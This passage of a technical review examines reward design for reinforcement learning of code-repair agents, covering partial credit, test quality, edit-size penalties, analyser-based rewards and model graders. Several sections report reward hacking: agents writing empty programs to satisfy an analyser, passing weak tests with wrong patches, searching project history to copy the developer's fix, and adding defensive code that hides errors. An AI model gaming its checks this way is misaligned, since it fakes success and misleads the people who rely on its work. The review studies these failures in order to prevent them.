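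Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, gave partial credit on tasks that have no tests. Their agent repairs C and C++ code that no longer compiles. A successful build doesn't show that a repair is correct, because the agent could comment out the faulty lines, so a judge model also assesses whether the code does the same as the developer's repair. The reward is 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles but fails the judge's check, and 1 if it passes both checks. The binary version gives 1 for passing both checks and 0 otherwise.

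The two rewards produced similar models:

| Measure | Layered reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs, out of 400 test tasks | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Patches that compile, on the same tasks | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| Rollouts late in training that the agent ended itself | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Rollouts late in training that hit the step limit | 2.7% | 4.4% |

The difference in correct repairs is only two tasks. The binary run also had longer rollouts, and its late rollouts hit the step limit more often, which fits the team's view that partial credit keeps training stable. But the team ran each version once and reports no significance test for this comparison. The judge's verdicts also differed from those of human reviewers on 40 of 400 audited patches.

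The binary run also continued from a model already trained with the layered reward, so the experiment shows the effect of removing partial credit partway through training rather than never using it. The earlier study's switch from pass rate to binary reward was a similar test, and it made little difference there too.

Changing the credit for individual steps had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues kept the layered reward and used a model's scores to weight each step, correct repairs rose from 48% to 53%. This increase, measured on the same 400 tasks, is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.006). CodeLift also shows that credit for intermediate steps helped more than partial credit for the final patch on SWE-bench Verified.

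### Why the results disagree

The two studies of pass rates agree more than their headline results suggest. Neither found the raw pass rate better than a binary reward. Fixed difficulty weights didn't help in either study, and Xu and colleagues saw a clear drop in performance when they tried them on repositories. The gains came from methods that update the weights as the agent learns or give credit for intermediate versions of the code.

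The type of task is probably part of the reason the raw pass rate roughly matched the binary reward on single programs but ruined training on repositories. The model writes a competition program from scratch, so any test the program passes reflects the model's own code. In a repository, the agent gets credit for code that was already there. This can't be the whole reason, because the harmonic mean gives the two kinds of test equal influence however many there are of each, yet it only matched the binary reward.

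The two experiments also differ in how often a binary reward gave no training signal because every attempt in a group received the same reward. At the same success rate, this happens more often in smaller groups. Rewards differed within only 48% of groups in the binary run of Xu and colleagues' study of single programs, compared with 75% in the CodeLift run, even though the former used groups of 16 attempts and CodeLift used groups of 8. Partial credit could therefore add a signal in a larger share of groups in the study of single programs.

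Model size could also matter, but these experiments can't isolate its effect because task type changed with it. The models with 4 to 7 billion parameters solved single-program tasks, while the 30-billion-parameter model worked on repositories.

Finally, some of the differences are too small to interpret. *Arctic-SWE*, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on repository tasks, found that differences below about 2 points can arise between runs of the same recipe. That figure applies to averages over several checkpoints, and single checkpoints vary more. By this standard, CodeLift's total gain of 3.7 points is probably real, but the 1.2 points that its weights add on Verified may not be. The pass rate's 2.2-point deficit on Qwen3-4B is borderline.

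### Better tests with a binary reward

All these methods depend on the tests being right. A wrong patch that passes every test gets full marks under partial credit, just as it does under a binary reward. Snowflake, the data company behind *Arctic-SWE*, gives an example from a public training set. The task is to rename EnumMeta to EnumType in a project, following the same change in Python. A patch that only adds the line "EnumType = EnumMeta" renames nothing, but it passes all 20 tests because they check only that the new name exists.

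To find out how common such tasks are, *Arctic-SWE* audited 21,099 tasks from three public collections. Of these, 17,861 passed the usual check, which runs the tests with and without the developer's patch. An agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task, such as a fix that covers the reported case but not the general one, and ran the training grader on them. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward. On another 17.6%, the tests were too strict and rejected correct patches that differed from the developer's.

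A model decided which patches were wrong, so some of these verdicts may be mistaken. But the agent may also have missed wrong patches that would have passed, which would make the problem more common than the audit suggests. The figures also don't measure how often an agent in training would write such a patch.

The team tested two remedies on Qwen3.5-4B while keeping the reward binary. The first was to remove bad tasks, which left 7,500 whose issue, tests and developer's patch agreed. For 1,233 of these, the auditing agent had rewritten the issue to mention something the tests required. A model trained on the 7,500 tasks beat a model trained on 7,500 rejected tasks at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because all the rejected tasks had failed the audit, whereas about 42% of an ordinary unfiltered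 set would have passed.

The second remedy, repairing the tests, allowed a cleaner comparison. An agent added checks to the loose test suites. The developer's patch still had to pass, and each check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The agent managed this for 92% of the suites. The team then trained one model on 4,889 tasks with the original tests and another on the same tasks with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests did better at every checkpoint. It solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

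The model with the stronger tests still appeared to learn less during training. By step 250, it had solved 29.0% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the model with the original tests. Snowflake attributes the gap to wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. New checks that reject valid solutions could explain some of the gap, but a model trained with many such checks would be unlikely to do better on new issues.

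Most of the team's comparisons rest on a single run, as CodeLift's do. The gains are of similar size, but they come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which remedy works better. The two might also work well together, because stronger tests leave more groups in which every rollout fails, and those are the groups where partial credit can help. None of these teams trained a model with both.

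Even good tests don't stop an agent from copying the developer's fix, because the copy is correct. When Snowflake left the projects' later history in place for one training run, the share of rollouts that searched that history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

### Patches that already pass

Like simpler forms of partial credit, CodeLift can't distinguish a one-line fix from a sixty-line one if both pass every test. Its weights add up to 1, so both fixes get full marks, but if every patch in a group passes, all the weights are zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Xu and colleagues ask for minimal changes in their agent's prompt, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent complies.

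Snapshots penalise later edits only when those edits break something. If the agent fixes the bug and then adds fifty lines of harmless guards, the snapshot and the final patch get the same score, and the steps that added the guards get as much credit as the fix. Stronger tests can change whether a guard helps a patch pass, but they don't penalise a guard that does nothing.

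## Experiments with rewards for code quality and small edits

A grader has to examine the code as well as the test results to penalise a guard that does nothing. Researchers have tried this by measuring how much existing code a patch changes and by counting the faults that an analysis tool finds in the new code. Most of their experiments use single functions rather than whole repositories.

### Repairs with a known smallest fix

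Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A program put one or two small faults into each solution, for example by turning < into <= or shifting a list index by one, and the team kept the altered solution only if it failed the tests. The smallest repair undoes the faults. About half of these repairs change a single token, and none touches more than two lines, in functions that average about ten lines.

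Let C be the faulty code, G the smallest repair and M the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that must change to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Written as a formula, the study's excess edit distance is

e = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a faulty function has 110 tokens, one of them wrong. A model corrects that token and adds 40 tokens of input checks, about four lines. It has made 41 changes and its version has 150 tokens, so e = 41/150 − 1/110, or about 0.26.

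Excess edit distance agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models wrote them. When a majority preferred one repair, that repair had the lower excess edit distance in 95% of cases for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness to the original. Added cognitive complexity, the study's other measure, matched the majority in only 73% and 69% of cases. In an audit of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, but 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

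The team tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. One prompt ended "Fix and complete my function", and the other added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible. These are results for some of the models with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity | Passed, with the request | Excess, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
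| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 1.02 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 3.83 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

Across all 50 combinations, the request cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Models that changed less code also tended to solve more problems, though that may be specific to these tasks, where the right answer is always tiny. Neither reasoning nor larger model size reliably reduced over-editing. In one model family, excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

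GPT-5.5 then labelled the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess, which came from five frontier models. Each repair could have several labels. GPT-5.5 found defensive code in 64% of them, a rewritten data flow in 63%, and changed outputs or side effects in 35%. Without GPT-5.5's own repairs, the share with defensive code was 53%. In one example, a function was supposed to write one record per line, but GPT-5.5 made it write a single JSON array, and the tests still passed.

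### Training a model to make small repairs

To see whether training could change this behaviour, Zhu and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and 4,141 programs with one to ten faults each. They compared four methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the smallest repair. In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, it imitates the three closest to the reference repair among its own passing attempts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer its smallest passing edit to its largest. In group-relative reinforcement learning, the model makes 16 attempts per program. The reward is

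r = 0.1 − e if the repair passes, and r = −0.2 if it fails

A passing repair with an excess of 0.3 therefore earns the same as a failed one, and a passing repair with a larger excess earns less. In the 110-token function, the excess reaches 0.3 once the model adds about 48 unnecessary tokens, or roughly five lines. GPT-5.5's average excess in the table is almost exactly 0.3. Unlike a multiplicative gate, this reward doesn't guarantee that passing the tests earns more than failing them. But a failed repair earns −0.2 however small it is, so the model gains nothing by leaving the code alone.

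The team tested each trained model on 400 programs, once with the fault types used in training and once with 20 new types, such as swapping min and max or replacing break with continue. It also ran LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Passed, known fault types | Passed, new fault types | Excess, new fault types | Added complexity, new fault types | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
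|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 | −14.9 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.501 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo particular faults, and the model's pass rate halved when the faults were new. Its tiny average excess is misleading because the average includes only repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning solved about as many programs with new faults as DPO, with roughly half the excess, and was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score.

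The other methods that sampled repairs learned from only eight attempts per program. When the team limited reinforcement learning to eight as well, it still had a lower excess than those methods, at 0.030, with a pass rate of 76.3%. The preference for small edits also seems fairly easy to learn, since training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, gave a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051.

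### The same training with a binary reward

In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks with different rewards and tested it on the new fault types:

| What the reward measured | Passed | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
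| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The model rewarded only for passing tests had almost four times as much excess editing as the model whose reward also penalized edit size. This is direct evidence that a size penalty reduces over-editing, at least on small functions. It doesn't show that the pass-or-fail reward caused over-editing, because the comparison leaves out the untrained model.

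In a second version of the experiment, with exactly one fault per program, the untrained model had an excess of 0.089. The models trained by reinforcement learning and rejection-sampled fine-tuning had about half as much excess as in the main experiment. If the same held for the untrained model, its excess in the main experiment would be about 0.18, close to the 0.189 after training on tests alone. That would fit the prediction that a binary reward mostly leaves existing habits in place. But the estimate is crude, since DPO's excess differed by a factor of seven between the two experiments.

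The size penalty did not visibly reduce correctness. The pass rate was 4.7 points higher with the penalty than without it, a difference of 19 programs that could be due to chance. In the one-fault version, the pass rate was 74.5% before reinforcement learning and 75.3% after.

However, these tasks favour a size penalty. Rewarding small edits alone gave a high pass rate, which the team attributes to how it built the dataset, in which correct solutions are also small. The result therefore can't show how the penalty would affect tasks that need large changes. Rewarding low complexity as well made the results worse, and the solutions even added more complexity than when the reward came from tests alone. The team suspects that the complexity measure is too coarse for such local repairs.

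Excess edit distance is both part of the reward and the main measure of success, so some improvement was to be expected. Added complexity also fell, although it wasn't part of the final reward. Counting changed lines or comparing syntax trees ranked the four training methods in the same order. However, these are all measures of the code's form and could improve together simply because the model writes less.

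The habit also carried over to real bugs in another language, Java. The team tested the trained models on bugs from the Defects4J collection that developers had fixed within one method. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. Because so few fixes passed, the average excess describes only the easiest bugs.

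### A capped penalty in repositories

*BoostAPR* uses a size penalty when training on whole repositories. Its score for a patch has the form

score = a × applies + b × pass rate − γ × min(η × size, maximum)

where "applies" is 1 if the patch fits the repository and 0 otherwise, size is the amount of changed code, and a, b, γ and η are weights. Since the paper gives no values for γ, η or the maximum, the following example uses invented ones.

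Let a be 0.2, b be 0.8 and γ be 1. The penalty is 0.005 per changed line, up to a maximum of 0.3, which it reaches at 60 lines. An issue needs a 100-line change. One patch makes that change and passes all 20 tests. Another patch changes one line, fixes nothing and passes the 19 tests that passed before the change.

| Patch | Applies | Tests | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary 100-line change | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.700 |
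| Useless one-line change | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.005 | 0.955 |

The useless patch scores higher despite the cap. With these weights, any one-line patch that passes more than 63% of the tests would outscore the correct solution. Lowering the maximum to 0.03 would fix this example, but on a task with 200 tests, a one-line patch that fails a single test would still outscore the correct solution. The maximum would have to be below 0.009 to prevent that, while a gate would avoid the problem for any number of tests.

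The reward model that *BoostAPR* trains on these scores receives only the patch and not the issue, so it has no information about whether the issue required a hundred lines. The agent resolved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified with this reward model and 38.9% with a version that received the full context. The patch-only version could still do worse on issues that need large changes, which the overall average wouldn't show.

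The effect of the size penalty is unknown. The paper's ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, cover the reward models, their inputs and the way they distribute credit among lines, but not the penalty. The paper also doesn't compare patch sizes before and after training. In one failure it describes, a bug in the plotting library matplotlib needed changes in two files, and the agent made only one of them. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of finding the second file. A size penalty could also encourage incomplete fixes, but nothing links this one to the penalty.

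### Rewards from program analysis

Small size is only one aspect of quality. Program analysis tools inspect code without running it and report problems such as unused variables, missing type annotations or unsafe database queries. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several of these tools with checks of their own and turned the findings into a reward. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the total weight, then

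quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × pass rate + 0.5 × quality

The format term checks that the answer contains one proper block of code. With these weights, a program that fails every test can earn more than one that passes them all. A failing program with no findings earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. A passing program with one medium-severity finding, which has a weight of 2.5, has a quality of 0.29 and earns 0.64.

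The training set contained 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, each with poor starter code to improve. The researchers compared models with and without training on the quality reward, using new problems:

| Model | Quality, without | Quality, with | Correctness, without | Correctness, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
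| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness holds for the two larger models, but the smallest lost more than a quarter of its correctness. The reward weights allow a model to trade correctness for quality, and clean code may be easier for a weak model to write than working code.

The quality scores in the table come from the same analyser as the reward, so they can't show whether the model had merely learned to satisfy it. To check, the researchers showed human raters 159 pairs of solutions from the Qwen model, one from each version, in random order and without labels. The raters preferred the quality-trained version in 78.6% of pairs, with a 95% interval of 71.6% to 84.3%. This is the study's only independent evaluation of quality, and it covers one of the three models. The raters only had to choose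 the snippet they thought was of higher quality, so they could have been responding to visible features such as type annotations. The researchers also warn that some of the paper's sample solutions may contain bugs.

Those samples also show that such a reward doesn't necessarily discourage defensive code. One quality-trained solution for multiplying the numbers in a list returns 1 if its input isn't a list, and silently skips any items that aren't integers. A caller who passes the wrong kind of data gets a plausible number instead of an error. Another solution computes a hash of its input but never uses the hash. The quality-trained code was still shorter on average.

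Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used a simpler score. In their method, REAL, quality is 1 if a detector finds no faults and 0 if it finds any. The reward is

r = α × quality + (1 − α) × pass rate

where α sets the balance, and code that doesn't run earns −1. For security, the detector traces how data moves through a program. If text typed by a user can reach a database command without a safeguard, an attacker could insert commands of their own, so the detector reports a fault. For maintainability, a tool called MyPy looks for missing or inconsistent type annotations.

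The team trained models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to write short programs, for which the reference solutions averaged about 130 to 200 tokens. Its main measure counts a program as a success only if it passes every test and the detector finds nothing. On a set of database tasks, REAL beat all the alternatives at every model size. On a broader set of security tasks, it did best at the two larger sizes, but imitating safe solutions worked slightly better for the smallest model.

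Requiring both conditions keeps useless code from counting as a success, but the evaluation again uses the detector that supplied the reward. Yao and colleagues designed the detector to miss as few faults as possible, sacrificing some precision, and it recognises safeguards by rules of thumb. A model could therefore learn to write safeguards that the detector recognises rather than code that resists attack. Running real attacks against the programs would test this.

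The choice of tool greatly affects the results of such evaluations. Kadam cites a study in which two security analysers examined the same generated code. Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of the programs, and CodeQL flagged between 9% and 17%.

### Empty programs and other ways to please an analyser

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded code quality alone. The model learned to hack this reward by writing programs that were empty or contained only comments, in which the detector found no faults. The researchers therefore added tests to the reward.

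Because the reward is a sum, some of the incentive remains. If α is 0.5, a harmless program that runs but passes no tests earns 0.5, while one that passes 80% of the tests but has one security fault earns 0.4.

The review by Kadam found the same problem in the wider literature, including trivial programs and fixes that satisfy the analyser but not human reviewers. Only 70 of its 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so most could not have detected damage elsewhere. Among results where a technique improved its target, nearly three in ten included no figure for correctness, and about another quarter showed unchanged, mixed or lower correctness.

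Kadam also re-tested ten techniques on four models, giving each the same number of model calls. The baseline, best-of-n sampling, generates several programs and keeps the one ranked highest, based largely on analyser findings. Fine-tuning and analyser feedback beat this baseline only on the issue counts of their own analysers. A judge model rated the code written with analyser feedback lower on every model. Planning, self-revision and prompting for quality did no better than the baseline in most comparisons on measures that the ranking didn't use.

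A larger comparison tested 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved their target over a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n sampling, about as many as expected by chance. 22 techniques did worse than best-of-n.

These results are a reason for caution about studies that compare a technique only with a single attempt and measure success with the technique's own tool. They count less against training than they may seem to, because best-of-n sampling needs several attempts for every request, whereas a trained model can keep its habits without extra computation per request. The re-test also covers many techniques other than reinforcement learning. Language models did the review's screening and data extraction, and its author checked their work. A second person who recoded a sample agreed on the direction of effects 79% of the time.

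Code length also affects complexity scores. Kadam cites an analysis of 787,562 pairs of functions, in which complexity measures carried little information once the researchers controlled for size. A reward that makes code shorter will therefore tend to lower its complexity score, even if the code is no easier to understand line by line. The drop in added complexity that Zhu and colleagues measured may partly reflect this effect. Language models used as judges can have the opposite bias, since they often favour longer answers.

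### From single functions to repositories

The best evidence for a size penalty comes from tasks in which the smallest repair is known. At first sight this rules the reward out for real issues, where nobody knows it. In fact, the reward of Zhu and colleagues depends on the reference repair much less than its formula suggests. For a passing repair, it can be written as

r = 0.1 + d(G, C) − d(M, C)

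All attempts at a task share the same faulty code and reference, so d(G, C) is the same for each. If every attempt passes, subtracting the group mean removes this term, and the algorithm favours smaller patches. The reference matters only in groups with failures, where it determines how large a passing patch can be before it earns less than a failing one. A penalty that applies only among passing patches would not need a reference.

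A reward based on running tests has the advantage that it doesn't require the model to imitate the developer's solution. In *BoostAPR*, 41% of the correctly fixed bugs shared less than half of their tokens with the reference patch. In the same paper, an agent rewarded for textual similarity to the reference patch resolved 35.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.3% for an agent whose reward was based mainly on running the tests.

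The scale of the measure would have to change, though. Sixty unnecessary lines are a drastic rewrite of a ten-line function. If the grader divided by the length of a 2,000-line file, the same lines would give an excess of only about 0.03 and barely lower the reward.

Repository agents probably also have less to gain from a reward for small edits. In the experiment on single functions, models were asked to "fix and complete" the code and returned the whole function, so they could easily rewrite it. Repository agents edit files in place, and Goel and colleagues found little excess outside test files in the agents' SWE-bench Verified patches.

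A bigger difference is that repository tasks often call for additional work, such as documentation or a second fix for a parallel bug. A size penalty would discourage this work whenever the tests don't check it. Zhu and colleagues restrict their claims to local repairs for a similar reason, and exclude new features and architectural changes.

Scores from program analysis have the reverse problem, since they can encourage unnecessary edits. A repository usually contains old code with missing annotations, long functions and other problems that the analysis reports. If the grader analyses whole files, an agent can raise its score by tidying code that the user never mentioned. The grader could instead count only the problems that a patch adds, but the agent might still make a larger change than the reviewer wanted, for example by splitting up a long function to avoid adding one problem. None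 of these studies trained a repository agent with and without such a score, or with and without a size penalty, while keeping everything else the same.

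## Experiments with models as graders

A size penalty deducts the same amount for sixty lines whether or not they are necessary. A language model can read the issue and the surrounding code along with the patch, so it could in principle tell which lines are necessary. Researchers have used such models to choose the best of several finished patches and to supply rewards during training, but a model that chooses patches well can still be a poor source of rewards.

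### How a model grades with a rubric

The method in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* starts with a rubric agent, in most experiments Claude Sonnet 4.5. It receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has 30 turns to search files, read code and run commands, but no access to the hidden tests, the developer's patch or the project's history. It then writes criteria of four kinds:

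| Kind | Number | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 4 to 8 | Whether the edits are minimal, in the right place and sufficient |
| Spec alignment | 3 to 6 | Whether the patch does what the issue asks |
| Integrity | 3 to 6 | Whether the patch avoids weakened tests, broad refactoring and new dependencies |
| Runtime | 3 to 6 | Whether the code should behave as intended when it runs |

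The weights run from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A judge model, GPT-5, then checks the patch against the criteria without running any code. The score is the weight of the criteria the patch meets divided by the total weight. The judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which can sway a grader.

One sample rubric concerns a bug in matplotlib. Saving a figure that contained a small inset plot could crash the program, because the code that positions the inset had no reference to the figure. The rubric has 22 criteria, including these (reworded):

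| Kind | Criterion |
|---|---|
| File change | The fix stays inside one method and leaves unrelated methods and classes alone |
| File change | The fix stores a reference to the figure before the code needs it |
| Spec alignment | The fix works when the user saves the figure with tight margins |
| Integrity | The patch doesn't weaken or skip the existing tests for insets |
| Runtime | The inset keeps its correct position and size |

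A patch by the model Qwen3-32B is an example of defensive code. It returns a box of zero size if the information it needs is missing or an error occurs. This stops the crash, and the patch passes all the benchmark's tests, but matplotlib now ignores the inset when it calculates the margins. The patch scored low because the rubric requires the inset to keep its place.

The scope criterion alone would not have caught this guard, because the guard is inside the one method that the fix may change. Breaking a scope criterion also has a limited effect on the total score. If the 22 criteria had an average weight of 2, a patch that broke one must-have scope rule and met every other criterion would still score 41/44, or 0.93. In FrontierCode, by contrast, breaking a blocker reduces the score to zero.

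*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a similar rubric agent that grades the steps of a rollout. Its criteria can specify which function should change and which behavior must stay the same. They can also cover the coding agent's conduct, such as repeating useless checks.

### Agreement with tests

To test the rubrics, the researchers had two models attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. They then compared several ways of picking one of the 16 patches. These are the shares of tasks that the chosen patches resolved:

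| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Greatest similarity to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The benchmark's own tests (the maximum possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

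The rubrics achieved roughly 60% of the possible gain over random choice. Exploring the repository helped, as results were 4.0 and 1.4 points lower when the same model wrote the rubrics from the issue alone. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, illustrates the difference with an issue in the web framework Django. With access to the code, the agent names the file to change and the interface to preserve, whereas without access it asks only that the patch touch the right code path, so the judge has to work out what that means.

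Rubric scores also agree fairly well with the tests. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random passing patch scores higher than a random failing one. A grader that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The rubrics reached 0.886. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, and those that lost points often did so for edits beyond the scope of the fix.

Some of those deductions are probably unfair. The developers' own patches averaged only 0.82 on the rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, losing points mainly on the file-change criteria, which can be too strict about where an edit is made. The matplotlib rubric, for example, requires storing a reference to the figure, so it would penalize a correct fix that worked another way.

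GPT-5 examined disagreements between the tests and the rubrics on a sample of 100 tasks. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so this isn't an independent check. If its labels are roughly right, a reward based on these rubrics would often score passing patches differently for bad reasons. GPT-5's grading was at least consistent, since its verdict varied on only two of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it graded each one five times.

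The researchers didn't train an agent on rubric scores. They leave that to future work and expect reward hacking to be one of the difficulties.

### Grades that select training examples

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rubric-based grader to produce better examples for a model to imitate. At each step of a rollout, the agent proposed three or five possible actions and the grader picked one to run. In another version, the agent carried out three alternative sequences of five or seven steps, and the grader compared the results in pairs. A finished rollout entered the training set only if its patch passed the tests.

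The grader applies four equally weighted criteria. An action should follow a standard debugging workflow, yield useful information, advance a sensible strategy and avoid errors. The team trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 rollouts from each method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| How the team selected rollouts | Tasks solved | Tasks with an avoidable error | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
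| Tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests, and the best of 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests, and the best of 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Tests, and the best of 3 seven-step sequences | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Tests, and the best of 3 five-step sequences | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

Before this training, the model solved 28.0%. All four versions with the grader did better than training on tests alone, but the grader also had access to the developer's patch. Its grades could therefore steer the agent towards the right file as well as towards good habits, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

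A grader can apparently help a model that is better at the task than the grader is. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that initially solved 48.0% of the benchmark, compared with the grader's 43%. The model reached 50.6% with the grader's help and fell to 46.8% when the team selected rollouts by tests alone. They attribute the 1.2-point fall to normal fluctuation, so the 2.6-point gain is also weak evidence.

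None of the four criteria concerns the size or scope of the patch, and the workflow includes writing an extra script to test edge cases, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-editing. The model also could not gradually learn to exploit the grader, as it could in reinforcement learning, because the team collected all the examples before training.

### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

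Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found that two graders of almost equal skill at selecting patches had very different effects in reinforcement learning. Each grader reads an entire rollout and the final patch, then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

where P is the probability that the grader assigns to each answer. Choosing the rollout with the highest score raised the resolve rate by 4.7 points with one grader and 4.5 with the other. As a reward, the better-calibrated of the two produced steady improvement, whereas training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

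Selection depends only on which patch comes top, but training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, two of them correct, and two graders score them. The advantage here is the score minus the group's mean:

| Attempt | Reliable grader: score | Reliable grader: advantage | Unreliable grader: score | Unreliable grader: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
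| Correct | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.05 |

Both graders pick the same correct attempt. But when used as rewards, the unreliable grader's scores discourage the other correct attempt and reinforce both wrong ones. Its AUC is 0.5, compared with 1 for the reliable grader. The AUCs of the two real graders differed by 0.095.

They also differed in calibration, which is how well a score matches the actual chance of success. If 60 of 100 patches with a score of 0.9 are correct, the grader is overconfident by 0.3. To measure this, the researchers sort rollouts into ten bins by score and calculate

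calibration error = sum over bins of (share of rollouts in the bin) × |share correct − mean score|

The grader that supported stable training had about a third of the other grader's calibration error. Shum and colleagues show that in a simple form of policy-gradient training, a perfectly calibrated grader gives the same expected update as the true outcomes. Group-relative training is less sensitive to calibration error, because subtracting the group's mean cancels any error that is the same for every attempt at a task. Poor calibration still harms this kind of training when the grader overrates some attempts more than others, such as those in a certain style.

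AUC isn't an ideal guide to group-relative training either. The researchers calculate it across 16,000 rollouts on 500 tasks, so a grader can raise its AUC by recognizing which tasks are easy, which doesn't help it compare attempts at the same task.

The experiment can't show whether calibration or AUC caused the collapse, because it compared only two graders, which differed in both and in their training data. The stable grader was trained on rollouts by several models on several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure. The unstable one was trained on one model's rollouts on one collection, with four failures for every success.

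### Tests, a model or both

Shum and colleagues trained their final grader, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 rollouts. Graders trained on very little data were badly calibrated, and one trained on 500 rollouts had seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000. The length of the rollouts was also an obstacle, because a grader limited to 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5% of the rollouts in full, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens.

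The team then trained an agent with tests alone, with SWE-RM alone and with a combination of the two. If s is the grader's score, the combined reward is

r = 1 + s if the patch passes

r = s − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish

r = s in all other cases

A passing patch therefore never earns less than a failing one. On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward led to a resolve rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. SWE-RM alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination. The team also tried a poorly calibrated grader and tested all four agents on other benchmarks:

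| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
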